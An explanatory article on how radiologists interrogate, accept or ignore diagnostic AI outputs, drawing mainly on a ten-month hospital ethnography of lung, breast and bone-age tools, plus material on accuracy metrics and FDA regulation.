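# How radiologists question and use diagnostic AI in hospitals

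## What does a diagnostic AI tool give a radiologist to work with?

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from images of the body, such as X-rays, mammograms, computed tomography (CT) scans and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. Diagnostic AI here means software that analyses the same images and produces its own finding, for example that a spot on a lung looks suspicious or that the bones of a child's hand match those of a typical ten-year-old. Most of the tools on the US market serve as decision support and leave the diagnosis to the doctor, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, a text from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The radiologist has to decide how much weight to give the software's finding alongside the other evidence.

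### From the scanner to the signed report

When a patient has a persistent cough, for example, their doctor may ask for a chest CT. A radiologist may first check the request to make sure the scan suits the doctor's question. A radiographer (in the United States, a technologist) runs the scanner and checks that the images are good enough to read. The images then go to the hospital's digital archive, and the scan joins the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next case. Emergencies go first, and other scans can wait a long time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, a UK survey, reported that more than a million imaging studies missed a 28-day reporting target in 2024/25.

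The radiologist opens the scan beside the patient's earlier scans and the referring doctor's question, scrolls through the slices, measures anything that looks wrong and dictates a report. The report describes the findings, interprets them and often recommends what to do next, which may be nothing, another scan in some months or a biopsy (removing a tissue sample for testing). In a teaching hospital, a trainee may write the first draft and a senior radiologist may correct it. Once the radiologist signs the report, it enters the medical record, and many referring doctors act on it without studying the images themselves. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that UK consultants spend about 48% of their working time on reporting. Meetings with other specialists, teaching and referrers' questions take up much of the rest.

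AI can be used at almost any point on this path. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) lists image acquisition, triage, worklist ordering, interpretation and reporting. It also found that no liability passes to the AI system as long as a radiologist or another clinician makes the final decision. The person who signs the report is therefore responsible for a cancer that both they and the software missed, and for a false alarm that the software raised and they accepted.

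### Marks, scores, measurements, alerts and drafts

The oldest and most familiar output is a mark, such as a circle or outline, that computer-aided detection (CAD) software draws around a place on the image that may be abnormal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes such software in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) as directing the clinician's attention to parts of an image. Each detection scheme looks for one type of abnormality, though a product may bundle several schemes. An unmarked scan may therefore still be abnormal. For example, a tool built to find lung nodules (small round spots that are sometimes early cancers) will leave a broken rib unmarked. The FDA also warns that a radiologist's performance with CAD can depend on the number, size and shape of the marks, how close they are to the real abnormality, and whether the radiologist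 knows what the software looks for.

A score goes further than a mark by characterising a finding. In July 2017 the FDA authorised the first diagnostic software of this class, QuantX, which assists with breast MRI. It computes an index for a lesion from numerical features of the image, and the radiologist consults that index as a second reader's opinion. Related outputs include measurements, such as the volume of a nodule or a bone age in years and months from an X-ray of a child's hand. Unlike a mark, a single number for a whole image does not show the radiologist where to look.

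Triage tools provide even less information. They move a suspected urgent scan up the reading queue or send someone an alert. Under the FDA's definition of this device class, the software provides nothing from its image analysis beyond the triage and notification. For example, the radiologist learns that a scan may show a brain bleed, but has to read the scan as usual to find the bleed or decide there is none.

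The newest output is a draft report, written by a vision–language model, which takes in images and produces text, for the radiologist to correct. The 2026 review cites one such system, Flamingo-CXR, and says experts rated its chest X-ray drafts as clinically acceptable under constrained conditions. In the United States, this use is still mostly a prospect. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, found no authorised device that uses generative AI, which composes text or images. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate such devices. In November, the company Harrison.ai announced that its report-drafting software had received a designation that gives a developer closer contact with the agency during review but does not permit sale (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

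When the radiologist sees an output matters as much as its form. With a second-reader tool, the radiologist reads the scan alone and forms an opinion before displaying the marks. With a concurrent tool, the marks are available throughout the reading. A triage alert comes earlier than either, so the radiologist opens the scan knowing that the software has flagged it. Second reading takes extra time, but it gives the radiologist an independent opinion to compare with the software's output. Concurrent reading can save that time, but nobody can tell afterwards what the radiologist would have seen without the marks. The 2026 review also describes a design that compares the radiologist's finished report with the AI's findings and raises an alert only where the two conflict.

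### How a network learns, and why its reasons stay hidden

Most current tools use neural networks. A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula. It takes the brightness of every point in the image, multiplies and adds these values through many layers, and produces a number, such as a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of cancer. The formula can have millions of multipliers, called weights, which are usually close to random before training.

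Developers set the network's weights by training it on labelled images. They feed in an image, such as a mammogram labelled "cancer", and compare the network's score with the label. If the score is 0.3 and the label counts as 1, the training program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. It repeats this over many thousands of images until cancerous images generally score higher than healthy ones. Developers then test the network on images that were not used in training and choose a threshold score above which the tool displays a mark or sends an alert.

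Nobody writes down what a tumour looks like at any stage. What the network learns is spread across its weights, and no single weight stands for "irregular edge" or "denser than last year". As a result, users cannot see why the tool gave a particular result, a problem known as opacity. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, told Knowable Magazine that physicians override about half of the warnings that electronic medical records produce, on drug interactions for example. Those warnings are easier to judge because they follow written rules, which doctors can check against what they already know. A neural network usually gives no reasons for its result. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, told the magazine that the radiologist therefore cannot tell whether a flagged spot is a false alarm or a real abnormality too subtle for the human eye.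 Some tools add a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing the areas that most affected the output.

Radiologists have as much reason to question the labels as the network. The labels are the answers that count as correct when someone trains or tests a tool, and radiologists and developers call them the ground truth or reference standard. According to the FDA, the reference standard establishes whether the disease is present, and sometimes also its location and extent. It may come from a biopsy or laboratory test, later scans or examinations, another device, or clinicians' judgment of the images.

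These sources differ in strength. A biopsy is strong evidence, but doctors take biopsies mainly from patients who already look suspicious. A patient whom everyone judged healthy may have no biopsy or later scan, so a missed cancer can be labeled "healthy" in the data. Experts can read any image, but their readings are opinions, and a network that learns from them also learns their mistakes. The FDA therefore recommends that companies describe how many clinicians set the reference standard, their experience and how the company resolved their disagreements. Those clinicians should not also be the readers in the test.

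### What the accuracy figures count

Suppose a hospital runs a tool on scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The tool flags 90% of the scans from patients with the disease and 10% of the scans from patients without it.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Tool does not flag it | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

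In a set of 1,000 scans, 100 of them from patients with the disease, a tool flags 90 of the diseased cases and leaves 810 of the 900 healthy ones unflagged. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it leaves unflagged, is also 90%. Yet its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the disease, is only 50%. Healthy patients outnumber diseased ones nine to one, so a 10% error rate among them produces 90 false alarms, as many as the correct ones. The unflagged results are more reliable, with 810 of 820 free of disease, but nothing distinguishes the 10 missed cases from the rest.

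Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the disease, is the figure that bears most directly on what a radiologist should do about a flag. It depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 people of whom ten are ill, it finds nine of them and raises 99 false alarms, so about one alarm in twelve is correct. On a test set in which half the cases are diseased, nine alarms in ten are correct. Companies often enrich their test sets with diseased cases because a study of a rare disease would otherwise need a very large number of patients. The FDA permits this but cautions that it biases predictive values, which then need to be corrected using an outside estimate of how common the disease is.

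Sensitivity and specificity figures apply only at one threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the tool catch more disease but also raise more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the chance that the tool scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. In the hospital above, the 100 diseased scans and 900 healthy ones form 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy scan. An AUC of 0.95 would mean that the diseased scan gets the higher score in 85,500 of these pairs, counting each tie as half.

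AUC is convenient for comparing tools because it does not depend on the choice of threshold or, in principle, on how common the disease is. For the same reason, it does little to help someone decide whether to believe a particular flag. The FDA recommends that companies also report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold where a reader would act, for example by calling a patient back for more tests.

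All these figures can describe either the software alone or a radiologist who uses it, and the two are easy to confuse. For CAD software in its "medical image analyzer" class, the FDA requires evidence that readers perform better with the tool. Companies typically have a group of radiologists read the same cases with and without it. For concurrent tools, the FDA suggests two sessions at least four weeks apart so that readers forget the cases. These studies mostly use old scans, and the FDA concedes that people may read differently when no patient's treatment depends on their answers.

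### Imaging AI in 2026

By September 2026, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries by Mesko's count, including 1,230 in radiology. The agency authorised six such devices in 2015 and 335 in 2025. The FDA has cautioned that the list is not exhaustive, and some of the radiology software only helps to acquire or improve images rather than detect disease.

A place on the list also does not mean that a tool has been shown to help patients. All but 61 of the devices came through the 510(k) route. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that in this route the FDA determines that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.

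Figures on actual use are scarcer. The best come from the UK, where the clinical director of every radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' census. The college's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that three-quarters of departments used AI in some form in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier. Departments most often used it to help interpret images (58%), followed by image acquisition (41%) and prioritising scans (26%). Only 11% used it to draft reports. In the United States, about 47% of 215 surveyed members of the Society of Breast Imaging had brought in AI for detecting breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*.

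## What did radiologists do when lung, breast and bone-age AI disagreed with them?

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) describe ten months of observing radiologists at a US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Three of its departments used AI, one to look for lung cancer, one to look for breast cancer and one to estimate children's bone age. In all three, the tools disagreed with the radiologists more often than they agreed. The lung radiologists examined the disputed findings and, by the researchers' account, regularly changed their conclusions. The breast and bone-age radiologists mostly kept their original judgments.

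### Ten months in the reading rooms

The researchers attended radiology conferences and vendors' events at the end of 2018 and began observing at Urbanside in January 2019. Over more than 500 hours, they watched 40 radiologists, who were licensed doctors or senior fellows (doctors finishing their specialist training), and took detailed notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses. They also held 12 formal interviews and had 21 short conversations with radiologists at the workstation or during breaks, often about a case the radiologist had just read. They collected technical papers, regulatory filings and vendors' documents about the tools.

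Urbanside is a teaching hospital, which suits this kind of study. Its radiologists train students and junior doctors, so they often explained their reasoning aloud as they worked, including doubts that did not appear in the final report.

Many of the 1,000 diagnoses involved no AI tool. The researchers also watched radiologists read during outages and for satellite sites that lacked the software, which helped them learn how the radiologists reasoned unaided. In *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, an interim paper on the same fieldwork, Lebovitz (2019) reported that about a third of the roughly 500 diagnoses observed by then involved AI. Neither paper gives the number of lung or breast reports that changed after the radiologist saw the AI result. Lebovitz and colleagues are summarising field notes when they write that something happened "regularly" or "in the majority of cases".

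In each department, the radiologist read the images and reached a provisional judgment before looking at the AI result, which made the software a second reader. One chest radiologist told Lebovitz that she left the AI's marks switched off until the end because her eyes would otherwise jump straight to them. This order also let the observers hear the radiologist's judgment before the AI result appeared and then see whether the result changed it.

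All three tools used neural networks, performed close to radiologists' own level in published results, and provided no explanation for their output. They did not change during the study, because US vendors had to seek new approval before changing an authorised product.

### Lung nodules

A chest CT produces two sets of cross-sections, one with slices 5 mm thick and the other with slices 1 mm thick. Urbanside's lung radiologists scrolled quickly through the thicker slices for an overview, then more slowly through the thin ones to look for nodules, which appear as small white circles against grey lung. Nodules are hard to identify because one scan can contain hundreds of these circles, most of them normal features such as blood vessels running through the slice.

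To tell a nodule from a vessel, the radiologist follows the dot through the neighbouring slices. A vessel continues as a path, while a nodule appears and then abruptly stops. The radiologist can also change the greyscale settings (windowing) to show differences in density. Even so, some spots stayed doubtful. When another physician phoned Dr. E about a possible nodule, she asked for time to look again and call back. The spot was so low in density that it looked almost like fat to her, but she decided it was a nodule after all.

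The lung radiologists also worried about missing nodules, because ribs can hide part of the lung and a scan is blurred if the patient fails to breathe in deeply. They worried less about the next step, judging whether a nodule was likely to be cancer, because they had fairly explicit criteria: the patient's risk, whether the nodule exceeded five millimetres and whether it had grown. When Dr. J saw that a three-millimetre nodule had been the same size on a scan five years earlier, she was satisfied that it was benign.

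After this first reading, the radiologist clicked an icon and the display jumped to the tool's first result, a circle around a spot on the CT. If the radiologist had found no nodules and the tool marked none, the case ended there, usually with some relief. More often the two disagreed. Sometimes the tool did not mark a nodule the radiologist had found, but more frequently it circled spots the radiologist had not flagged. The screen showed no reasons for the tool's results. Dr. V asked how the tool could know that one spot was a nodule and another was not.

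The lung radiologists then went back to the images. Lebovitz and colleagues call what they did "AI interrogation practices", their term for the things experts do to relate an AI result to their own judgment. In this department, that meant a fairly definite routine:

1. The radiologist zoomed in on the area the tool had marked.
2. They scrolled forwards and backwards through the neighbouring slices to examine the tissue around it.
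3. They changed the contrast to assess the spot's size, shape and density.
4. They opened earlier scans, if the patient had any, to see how the spot had changed over time.

These are largely the same techniques the radiologist had used in the first search. The mark gave them a particular place to apply them.

Dr. T had finished his own reading when the tool displayed three nodules that he had not flagged. Puzzled, he examined each area on the CT. He rejected one mark and added the other two nodules to his diagnosis. The paper does not report what happened to the patient, so whether either nodule mattered is unknown.

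Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish three ways interrogation can end. The radiologist may overrule the AI, as Dr. F did when he looked at two unexpected marks and recognised normal bits of bone protruding from the chest wall, which can resemble nodules. In reflective agreement, the radiologist adopts the AI's finding after examining it. In synthesis, the radiologist combines the two opinions into a new one. Agreement and synthesis are not always easy to tell apart. Dr. T's final list matched neither his first reading nor the tool's marks, so it looks like synthesis, but mark by mark it consists of one overruling and two agreements.

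A mark that radiologists overruled could still be useful to them. The disagreement made them less certain, but once they found an ordinary explanation for the mark, they reported their original diagnosis with more confidence than before. Several also valued the tool because it occasionally found a nodule they would have missed. Dr. V was reluctant to work without it. When its results failed to load one afternoon, she messaged the CT technician, then phoned, and read another case while she waited. After learning that the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times before writing the report without the tool's results.

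The interim paper reports a smaller effect in the same department. Lebovitz grouped the chest and breast radiologists together and wrote that the software made both pause briefly but rarely led to a meaningful change in diagnosis. The later paper deserves more weight because it draws on the full ten months and analyses the two departments separately. Most of the dismissive remarks in the interim paper also come from breast radiologists. But without a count of changed reports, a reader cannot tell how often "regularly" was. One chest radiologist quoted in 2019 said that she always checked the marks but was sceptical of them, because many were normal tissue and once in a while one was real. So a lung radiologist might examine every mark and still leave most reports unchanged.

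### Breast marks

Urbanside's breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent under three minutes on an average case. A mammogram there had four flat images and four three-dimensional ones, showing each breast from the side and from above. The radiologist zoomed in on each region, scrolled through the three-dimensional views several times and compared the left breast with the right, since a difference between them can be a warning sign.

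Early cancers are hard to see this way because they tend to appear as small bright patches, and healthy breast tissue can range from white to dark grey. Dr. C compared the search to looking for a snowball in a snowstorm.

Deciding whether an abnormality was malignant caused these radiologists more anguish than finding it. The evidence often conflicted, and colleagues disagreed about the same images. Dr. C once found a small grey oval on a mammogram. Its sharp edges, its stable appearance over several years and the patient's history, which suggested no raised risk, all favoured a benign finding. But she could not ignore its shape, so she called the patient back for more tests.

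At this point, the radiologist clicked once to overlay the AI tool's results on the mammogram. A star marked a suspected mass, a triangle marked calcifications (tiny flecks of calcium, which can be an early sign of cancer), and a plus sign marked both together. The results conflicted with the radiologist's judgment in the large majority of the cases the researchers observed. Occasionally the tool did not mark an area that worried the radiologist, but far more often it marked areas the radiologist was not worried about. Dr. C could not see how one marked group of calcifications differed from others on the same image that the tool had not marked.

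The breast department resembles the lung department up to this point, but its radiologists responded differently. They usually only glanced at the marked area and moved on, or as Dr. G put it, they would "blow off" the result. Dr. G said the tool picked up everything, including normal scars and calcifications that had not changed for years.

The radiologists had some reason to dismiss these marks. Dr. Z had already compared the mammogram with earlier ones and seen that a mass the tool marked was there a couple of years before. In such cases, the radiologist had examined the spot and reached a view before the mark appeared. But unlike Dr. T, they did not reconsider that view after seeing the mark, and the researchers seldom saw a mark change a final judgment.

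Radiologists gave a missing mark no more weight than an extra one. Dr. I said that if an area worried the radiologist, the lack of a mark could not be a reason to cancel a biopsy. This rule is defensible because detection software can miss disease and the radiologist is responsible for the report. But radiologists also tended to treat extra marks as false alarms, so the tool had almost no way to affect a diagnosis.

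Opinions in the department varied. Dr. B thought that the tool detected small calcifications better than she did, but that it also marked many that did not matter. A trainee told Lebovitz that false marks were worth tolerating for the sake of the most worrying findings. A senior colleague admitted to skipping the software when rushed, and another radiologist said that anyone who followed up every mark would raise so many false alarms that their specificity would be very low. Lebovitz reported in 2019 that trainees consulted the software more consistently than senior staff. The 2022 paper, however, found that junior and senior radiologists used the tools similarly, possibly because its 40 participants did not include residents, the most junior doctors in the earlier group.

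### Bone ages

Doctors ask for a bone-age reading when a child's growth or puberty seems delayed, and the result helps them decide whether to treat the child with growth hormone. The radiologist compares a single X-ray of the child's hand and wrist with an atlas, a book of standard X-rays that shows what a hand typically looks like at each age, and looks for the closest match. The radiologist then uses a table of standard deviations in the same book to check whether the bone age falls within the normal range for the child's age.

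Assessing bone age takes some judgment. The bones of one hand can mature at different rates, and Dr. D gave more weight to those nearer the fingertips, although she knew that endocrinologists, the specialists who treat growth disorders, preferred bones further down. Still, the pediatric radiologists considered the task easy, and one told Lebovitz that a high-school education was enough for it. They also expected a computer to be good at it, and were enthusiastic when a tool from a research institution arrived in 2018.

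The bone-age tool analysed each X-ray before the radiologist opened the case, and filled in the draft report with a bone age in years and months and a rating of "normal" or "abnormal". If the radiologist didn't change the bone age, the report went out with the software's number. Lebovitz reported that radiologists corrected the number in more than 68% of cases, by between one month and two and a half years. Lebovitz and colleagues likewise found that radiologists and the tool roughly agreed in only about a third of cases.

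That figure is surprising for a tool that agreed with pediatric radiologists more than 95% of the time in published tests. Much of the gap may arise because the two figures measure different things. The 95% is agreement on whether a bone age is normal or abnormal, while the radiologists at Urbanside were correcting the bone age itself, and two readers can differ by many months on bone age and still agree on whether it is normal. In one case from the interim paper, the patient was 18 years old. The atlas image for that age still showed a faint line where the bone had been growing, but the patient's X-ray showed none, so the radiologist settled on a bone age of 19. The tool had given 17 years and 4 months, which was 20 months lower. He went back to the atlas, kept his figure and remarked that the patient was normal either way.

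Dr. D's case was more like the disagreements that troubled the department. She compared the spaces between a boy's finger bones with the atlas images and judged his bone age to be between 8 and 9. The tool's estimate was between 9 and 10, and nearer to 10. To find out why, she checked the X-ray and the atlas again. She found nothing to support an age closer to 10 and concluded that the tool was overestimating.

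She had at least tried to examine the result. Lebovitz and colleagues do not count this as interrogation, because she could only look again at the same two sources, which gave her no new insight into the tool's number. She was not always so firm. In Lebovitz's fuller account of the scene, where the radiologist has a different pseudonym, she adds that she sometimes changes her mind after seeing the machine's figure. Elsewhere in that paper, she describes moving her own figure closer to the machine's. The disagreements also made her wonder whether she simply did not know how to read bone ages.

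The precision of the results also puzzled the department. Dr. D said she would have no answer if someone asked how she knew a bone age was 11 years and 8 months. One of her colleagues knew what a ten-year-old's and an eleven-year-old's hands looked like, but could not picture the hand of a child aged ten years and one month.

Some radiologists still accepted the tool's format of years and months. One who judged a bone age to be 14 left the tool's "14 years 2 months" in the report because two months were trivial compared with the normal variation between children. Another dictated a reading of 13 years and 4 months. When Lebovitz asked how she had arrived at it, she said she supposed she had been reporting that way since the AI started doing it. Neither she nor anyone else in the department could explain how the tool calculated the months.

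### What the lung radiologists could and could not check

None of the three tools gave reasons for its results, but the lung radiologists could check the findings. A circle on a CT marks the location of a supposed nodule, so the radiologist can examine that spot and judge whether a nodule is there. This doesn't show how the network arrived at the finding.

Dr. F, for example, decided that the tool had made its two marks because it picked up normal bone, and he may well have been right. But he inferred this from what he could see at the marked spots, and the network could have responded to some other feature of the image. He had good grounds for rejecting the marks, but he had not learned why the tool made them.

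This limits what interrogation can achieve. It works well when the radiologist has overlooked something they can recognise once they look in the right place. Dr. F valued the tool for this, saying he knew his limitations and that it made nodules stand out better. But if the network detected an abnormality too subtle for the human eye, a careful radiologist would zoom in, find nothing convincing and overrule a correct result. The radiologist could also accept a correct mark that the network had produced for a poor reason, with no warning that the same reasoning would fail on another patient.

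Dr. D and her colleague Dr. A once argued about whether the bone-age algorithm used the wrist bones. If it did, Dr. D thought she might have grounds to disagree with it, but neither doctor knew. Lebovitz and colleagues later learned from published papers that developers could produce saliency maps, or heatmaps, for this algorithm, but Urbanside had not installed them. A map might have helped the two doctors settle the question about the wrist, but it would not have shown whether 10 was a better answer than 8 or 9.

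*Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how a model reaches its recommendations, so that they can engage with it critically when deciding whether to change their own judgment. Dr. T reconsidered his judgment without this understanding, so it cannot be necessary for taking an AI result seriously. The paper argues more convincingly that such understanding would help doctors improve their practice. Dr. T learned that he had overlooked two nodules, but not how the network had distinguished them from the many other white circles on the scan.

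A leader of AI research at Urbanside told the researchers that users didn't need explanations if they could see that a tool performed well. The three departments offer little support for this view, because all their tools had strong published results and the radiologists still either checked the output case by case or disregarded it. Dr. E asked how anyone could trust the machine that much when the radiologist remained responsible.

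*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview and observation studies, also overstates the study's findings, but in the other direction. It summarises the study as finding that explainability is necessary but not sufficient for clinicians to engage with AI. Yet the lung radiologists engaged with a tool that explained nothing, so explainability was not necessary there. No department had a tool that gave explanations, so the researchers could not observe what difference explanations made. Lebovitz and colleagues say only that explanations may enable engagement without guaranteeing it, and they urge developers to keep working on them.

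### Engaged and unengaged augmentation

People often use "augmentation" to mean AI supporting professionals rather than replacing them, but Lebovitz and colleagues argue that the word covers two quite different things. In engaged augmentation, the expert works out how the AI result bears on their own judgment and is willing to change that judgment. In unengaged augmentation, the expert opens the result and then ignores it, or accepts it without much reflection. Counting clicks at Urbanside would have shown that all three departments used their AI, but not which kind of augmentation they practiced.

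Engagement is defined by what the expert does with the AI's result, whether or not they end up agreeing with it. Dr. F was engaged even though he rejected both of his marks, while a bone-age radiologist who accepted the software's number without thinking about it would not have been. The rate at which radiologists accept AI findings is therefore a bad measure of engagement, and a hospital that set its doctors an acceptance target would be encouraging agreement instead of engagement.

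The boundary can be hard to draw in practice. Dr. F dealt with his two marks quickly, as did a breast radiologist who dismissed a mark on an old scar. The researchers place them on different sides because Dr. F went back to the image and worked out what the marked spots were, whereas the breast radiologists tended to rely on their earlier conclusions. An observer sitting beside the radiologist could reasonably make that distinction, but it would be hard to recover from the hospital's records. Dr. D's second look at the atlas falls somewhere in between.

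The evidence on unengaged use is also uneven, because the paper describes many radiologists who ignored the AI and hardly any who accepted it blindly. The closest examples of blind acceptance are the radiologist who left the extra two months in the report and the one who began to report in months herself, and both involve small differences in an easy task. One hospital's habits in 2019 are therefore weak evidence of how often radiologists accept a wrong result because the software produced it.

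Lebovitz and colleagues argue that unengaged augmentation is essentially automation, because the expert cannot relate the AI's claim to their own. This fits a radiologist who signs whatever the software has filled in. It fits the breast department much less well, because a radiologist who dismisses nearly every mark still makes the diagnosis alone, as before the hospital bought the tool, but with an extra step.

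That step took time in every department, even on simple cases. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when a case is doubtful, but the software gave one for every patient, and its frequent disagreements made some routine readings difficult. One pediatric radiologist told Lebovitz that the bone-age tool slowed her down because she saw its result and did not trust it. The lung radiologists also spent extra time, but it led them to amend their reports or made them more confident in them, and Dr. F considered the time well spent. Only the lung department found the effort worthwhile, although all three had been positive about adopting AI.

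### Was it a mistake to ignore the tools?

The fieldwork cannot show whether radiologists were right when they disagreed with the tools. To judge whether a breast radiologist was right to dismiss a mark, the researchers would have needed to know whether the patient later developed cancer at that spot, and they had no such follow-up. For bone age, no later event would establish the child's true bone age on the day of the X-ray. Lebovitz notes that it is hard to tell whether the radiologist or the tool was more accurate, and that common practice is to treat the radiologist's opinion, or a consensus of several, as the gold standard. If the standard is the radiologist's own opinion, any decision to overrule the tool counts as correct.

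The study also did not measure whether engaging with the AI led to better diagnoses in the lung department. This gap is easier to overlook there because the radiologists behaved as one would hope. Some of the nodules they added to their reports may have been harmless and led only to further scans and worry. Lebovitz and colleagues also raise the possibility that experts who routinely come to agree with the AI could, over time, reproduce its errors.

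It is unclear how far the pattern extends beyond Urbanside, a well-resourced teaching hospital with highly regarded specialists. The researchers suspect that hospitals with fewer resources would see more unengaged use. Other research suggests that the lung radiologists' habits were not unique to them. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study about chest X-rays, several radiologists said they read the X-ray, formed a view, consulted the AI and then returned to the X-ray to examine any difference. The study relied on their own accounts and did not observe them at work. Galsgaard and Buch, who studied two Danish hospitals, found staff developing a new kind of expertise in when to trust, question or override AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Practice*, a thesis based on four radiology units at one US hospital, also examines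 how managers decided which tools to adopt.

The tools have also changed. The breast radiologists' low opinion of their software came from years of using products sold before 2020, and a current product might mark fewer harmless scars. That would remove one of their complaints, though radiologists who had learned to dismiss the marks might take a while to notice. Lebovitz observed that users tended to settle on an opinion of a tool early and had no way to see whether its quality had since improved.

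One patient's case shows how little the hospital could learn from these disagreements. A breast radiologist had noticed a suspicious area on a mammogram and asked for more images. A week later Dr. L read the new images, checked the original mammogram, and saw that the AI had not marked the area. She judged it benign. If she was correct, the AI had been right a week earlier, and a radiologist who gave weight to the missing mark might have spared the patient a second visit. But Dr. L's reading was the only evidence that the area was benign.

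## Why did only the lung radiologists examine the AI's findings?

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why the lung radiologists checked the AI's findings when the other two departments mostly did not. The tool reduced their uncertainty, they were under less time pressure than the breast radiologists, and CT scans gave them more information for checking the findings. The researchers offer these as ideas for future research. Another explanation fits the breast department at least as well: its radiologists had learned over the years that checking the software's marks was rarely worth the effort.

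### Uncertainty, time and material to check

The departments differed in all three of the suggested respects, and in others too.

| | Lung | Breast | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tool reduce uncertainty? | Yes, once the radiologist had checked | Seldom | No, it added doubt to an easy task |
| Workload | Heavy, but no time per case reported | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight bone ages a day, among 40–50 other cases |
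| Material for checking | Hundreds of adjustable slices, earlier scans | Eight images, earlier mammograms, health records | One X-ray and an atlas |
| What the tool displayed | A circle on a spot | A symbol on a spot | An age in years and months |
| Time in use | Several years | Several years | Since 2018 |

The circles addressed the lung radiologists' main worry, which was overlooking a nodule. A star on a mass was little help to the breast radiologists, who found it harder to judge whether a mass was malignant than to spot it. The pediatric radiologists had few doubts for their tool to reduce. Some breast radiologists, however, thought the tool could add something in very dense breasts, where cancers are hardest to see.

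Reduced uncertainty cannot fully explain why the lung radiologists checked the AI's results, though, because it was partly a result of checking. The AI's results initially made these radiologists less certain as well, and their confidence recovered only after they had gone back to the CT. They may have expected, from earlier cases, that a second look would resolve their uncertainty.

Time pressure is a good explanation for why the breast radiologists did not examine the AI's findings. A hundred patients at three minutes each take five hours, before any meetings, biopsies or phone calls. Time pressure explains less about the pediatric radiologists, who had roughly half as many cases and still did not examine the bone-age tool's findings. The lung radiologists were also overextended, and without a figure for their time per scan, it is unclear how much more time they had.

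The amount of material available for checking could explain why the bone age radiologists didn't examine the AI's findings, but not why the breast radiologists didn't. For bone age, the radiologist could only look again at an X-ray and an atlas they had just compared. The breast radiologists could check three-dimensional views and earlier mammograms, among other material, but still usually only glanced at the AI's marks.

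For bone age, the main obstacle to examining the AI's findings may have been the form of its output rather than the single X-ray. In the interview study about chest X-rays described earlier, radiologists said they went back to the image when the AI disagreed with them. A bone age in years and months doesn't indicate which part of the image to recheck.

### Why three departments are too few

The lung and breast departments differed in workload, images, disease and probably the share of marks worth a second look. Any of these, or several together, could account for the difference in behaviour, so comparing the departments can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Enthusiasm for AI and published accuracy are unlikely causes, because radiologists in all three departments had similar, positive attitudes to adopting AI, and all three tools had strong published results.

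The three suggested factors give too little weight to the share of marks that are useful. Lebovitz and colleagues did not count false marks in either department, and lung radiologists complained about them too. But correct marks are much more common on chest CTs because, as one of the lung radiologists, Dr. Y, put it, almost everyone has nodules. A lung radiologist who checks a circle and finds a small, probably harmless nodule can add it to the report and feel that the software has helped, whereas a breast radiologist who checks a star and finds a harmless mass has gained nothing. Screening finds only about four or five cancers per 1,000 women, so nearly every mark on a screening mammogram ends this way. Even if the two tools were equally good at their tasks, lung radiologists would find it useful to check a mark far more often than breast radiologists would.

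The best argument for the rival explanation comes from Lebovitz and colleagues' own report that the breast radiologists based their low opinion of the tool on years of spending time on unexplained results that differed from theirs. The lung department had also used its software for several years, so length of use cannot explain the difference between the departments. The rival explanation is that they differed in how often checking a result had proved useful.

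### What breast radiologists did with earlier software

The history of CAD for mammograms offers a partial test, because researchers watched breast radiologists use it for the first time. In the 1990s, Hartswood and Procter observed work at six UK breast-screening centres and studied how radiologists used PROMAM, a prototype the researchers were helping to develop (*Computer-Aided Mammography*, 2000). PROMAM printed a small paper copy of the mammogram, with outlines called prompts around possible masses and clusters of calcifications.

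In one of their studies, three radiologists thought aloud as they reviewed 144 cases with 343 prompts. They behaved much as Urbanside's lung radiologists did two decades later. One looked again at a region the software had circled and dismissed the prompt only after deciding that the region was normal tissue seen at a slightly different angle. Another could see no calcium where a prompt indicated some, and worried that the software had detected something she could not. The radiologists also compared prompted features with similar unprompted ones to work out what the software responded to.

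Some of their theories were wrong. They assumed that certain prompts marked a difference between the left and right breasts, but the algorithm tended to mark dense patches of tissue, which sometimes happened to be asymmetrical.

The radiologists' behaviour changed when they had more cases to read. In a small trial, five radiologists read sets of about 100 old cases, drawn from a pool of 2,002 that included 102 proven cancers. They soon recognised typical false prompts by their shape and position. Calcified blood vessels, for example, produced a distinctive outline, some of which the radiologists could identify from the paper sheet alone. Two said that, depending on this first impression, they might look back at the mammogram less carefully or not at all. One reported predicting about half the prompts.

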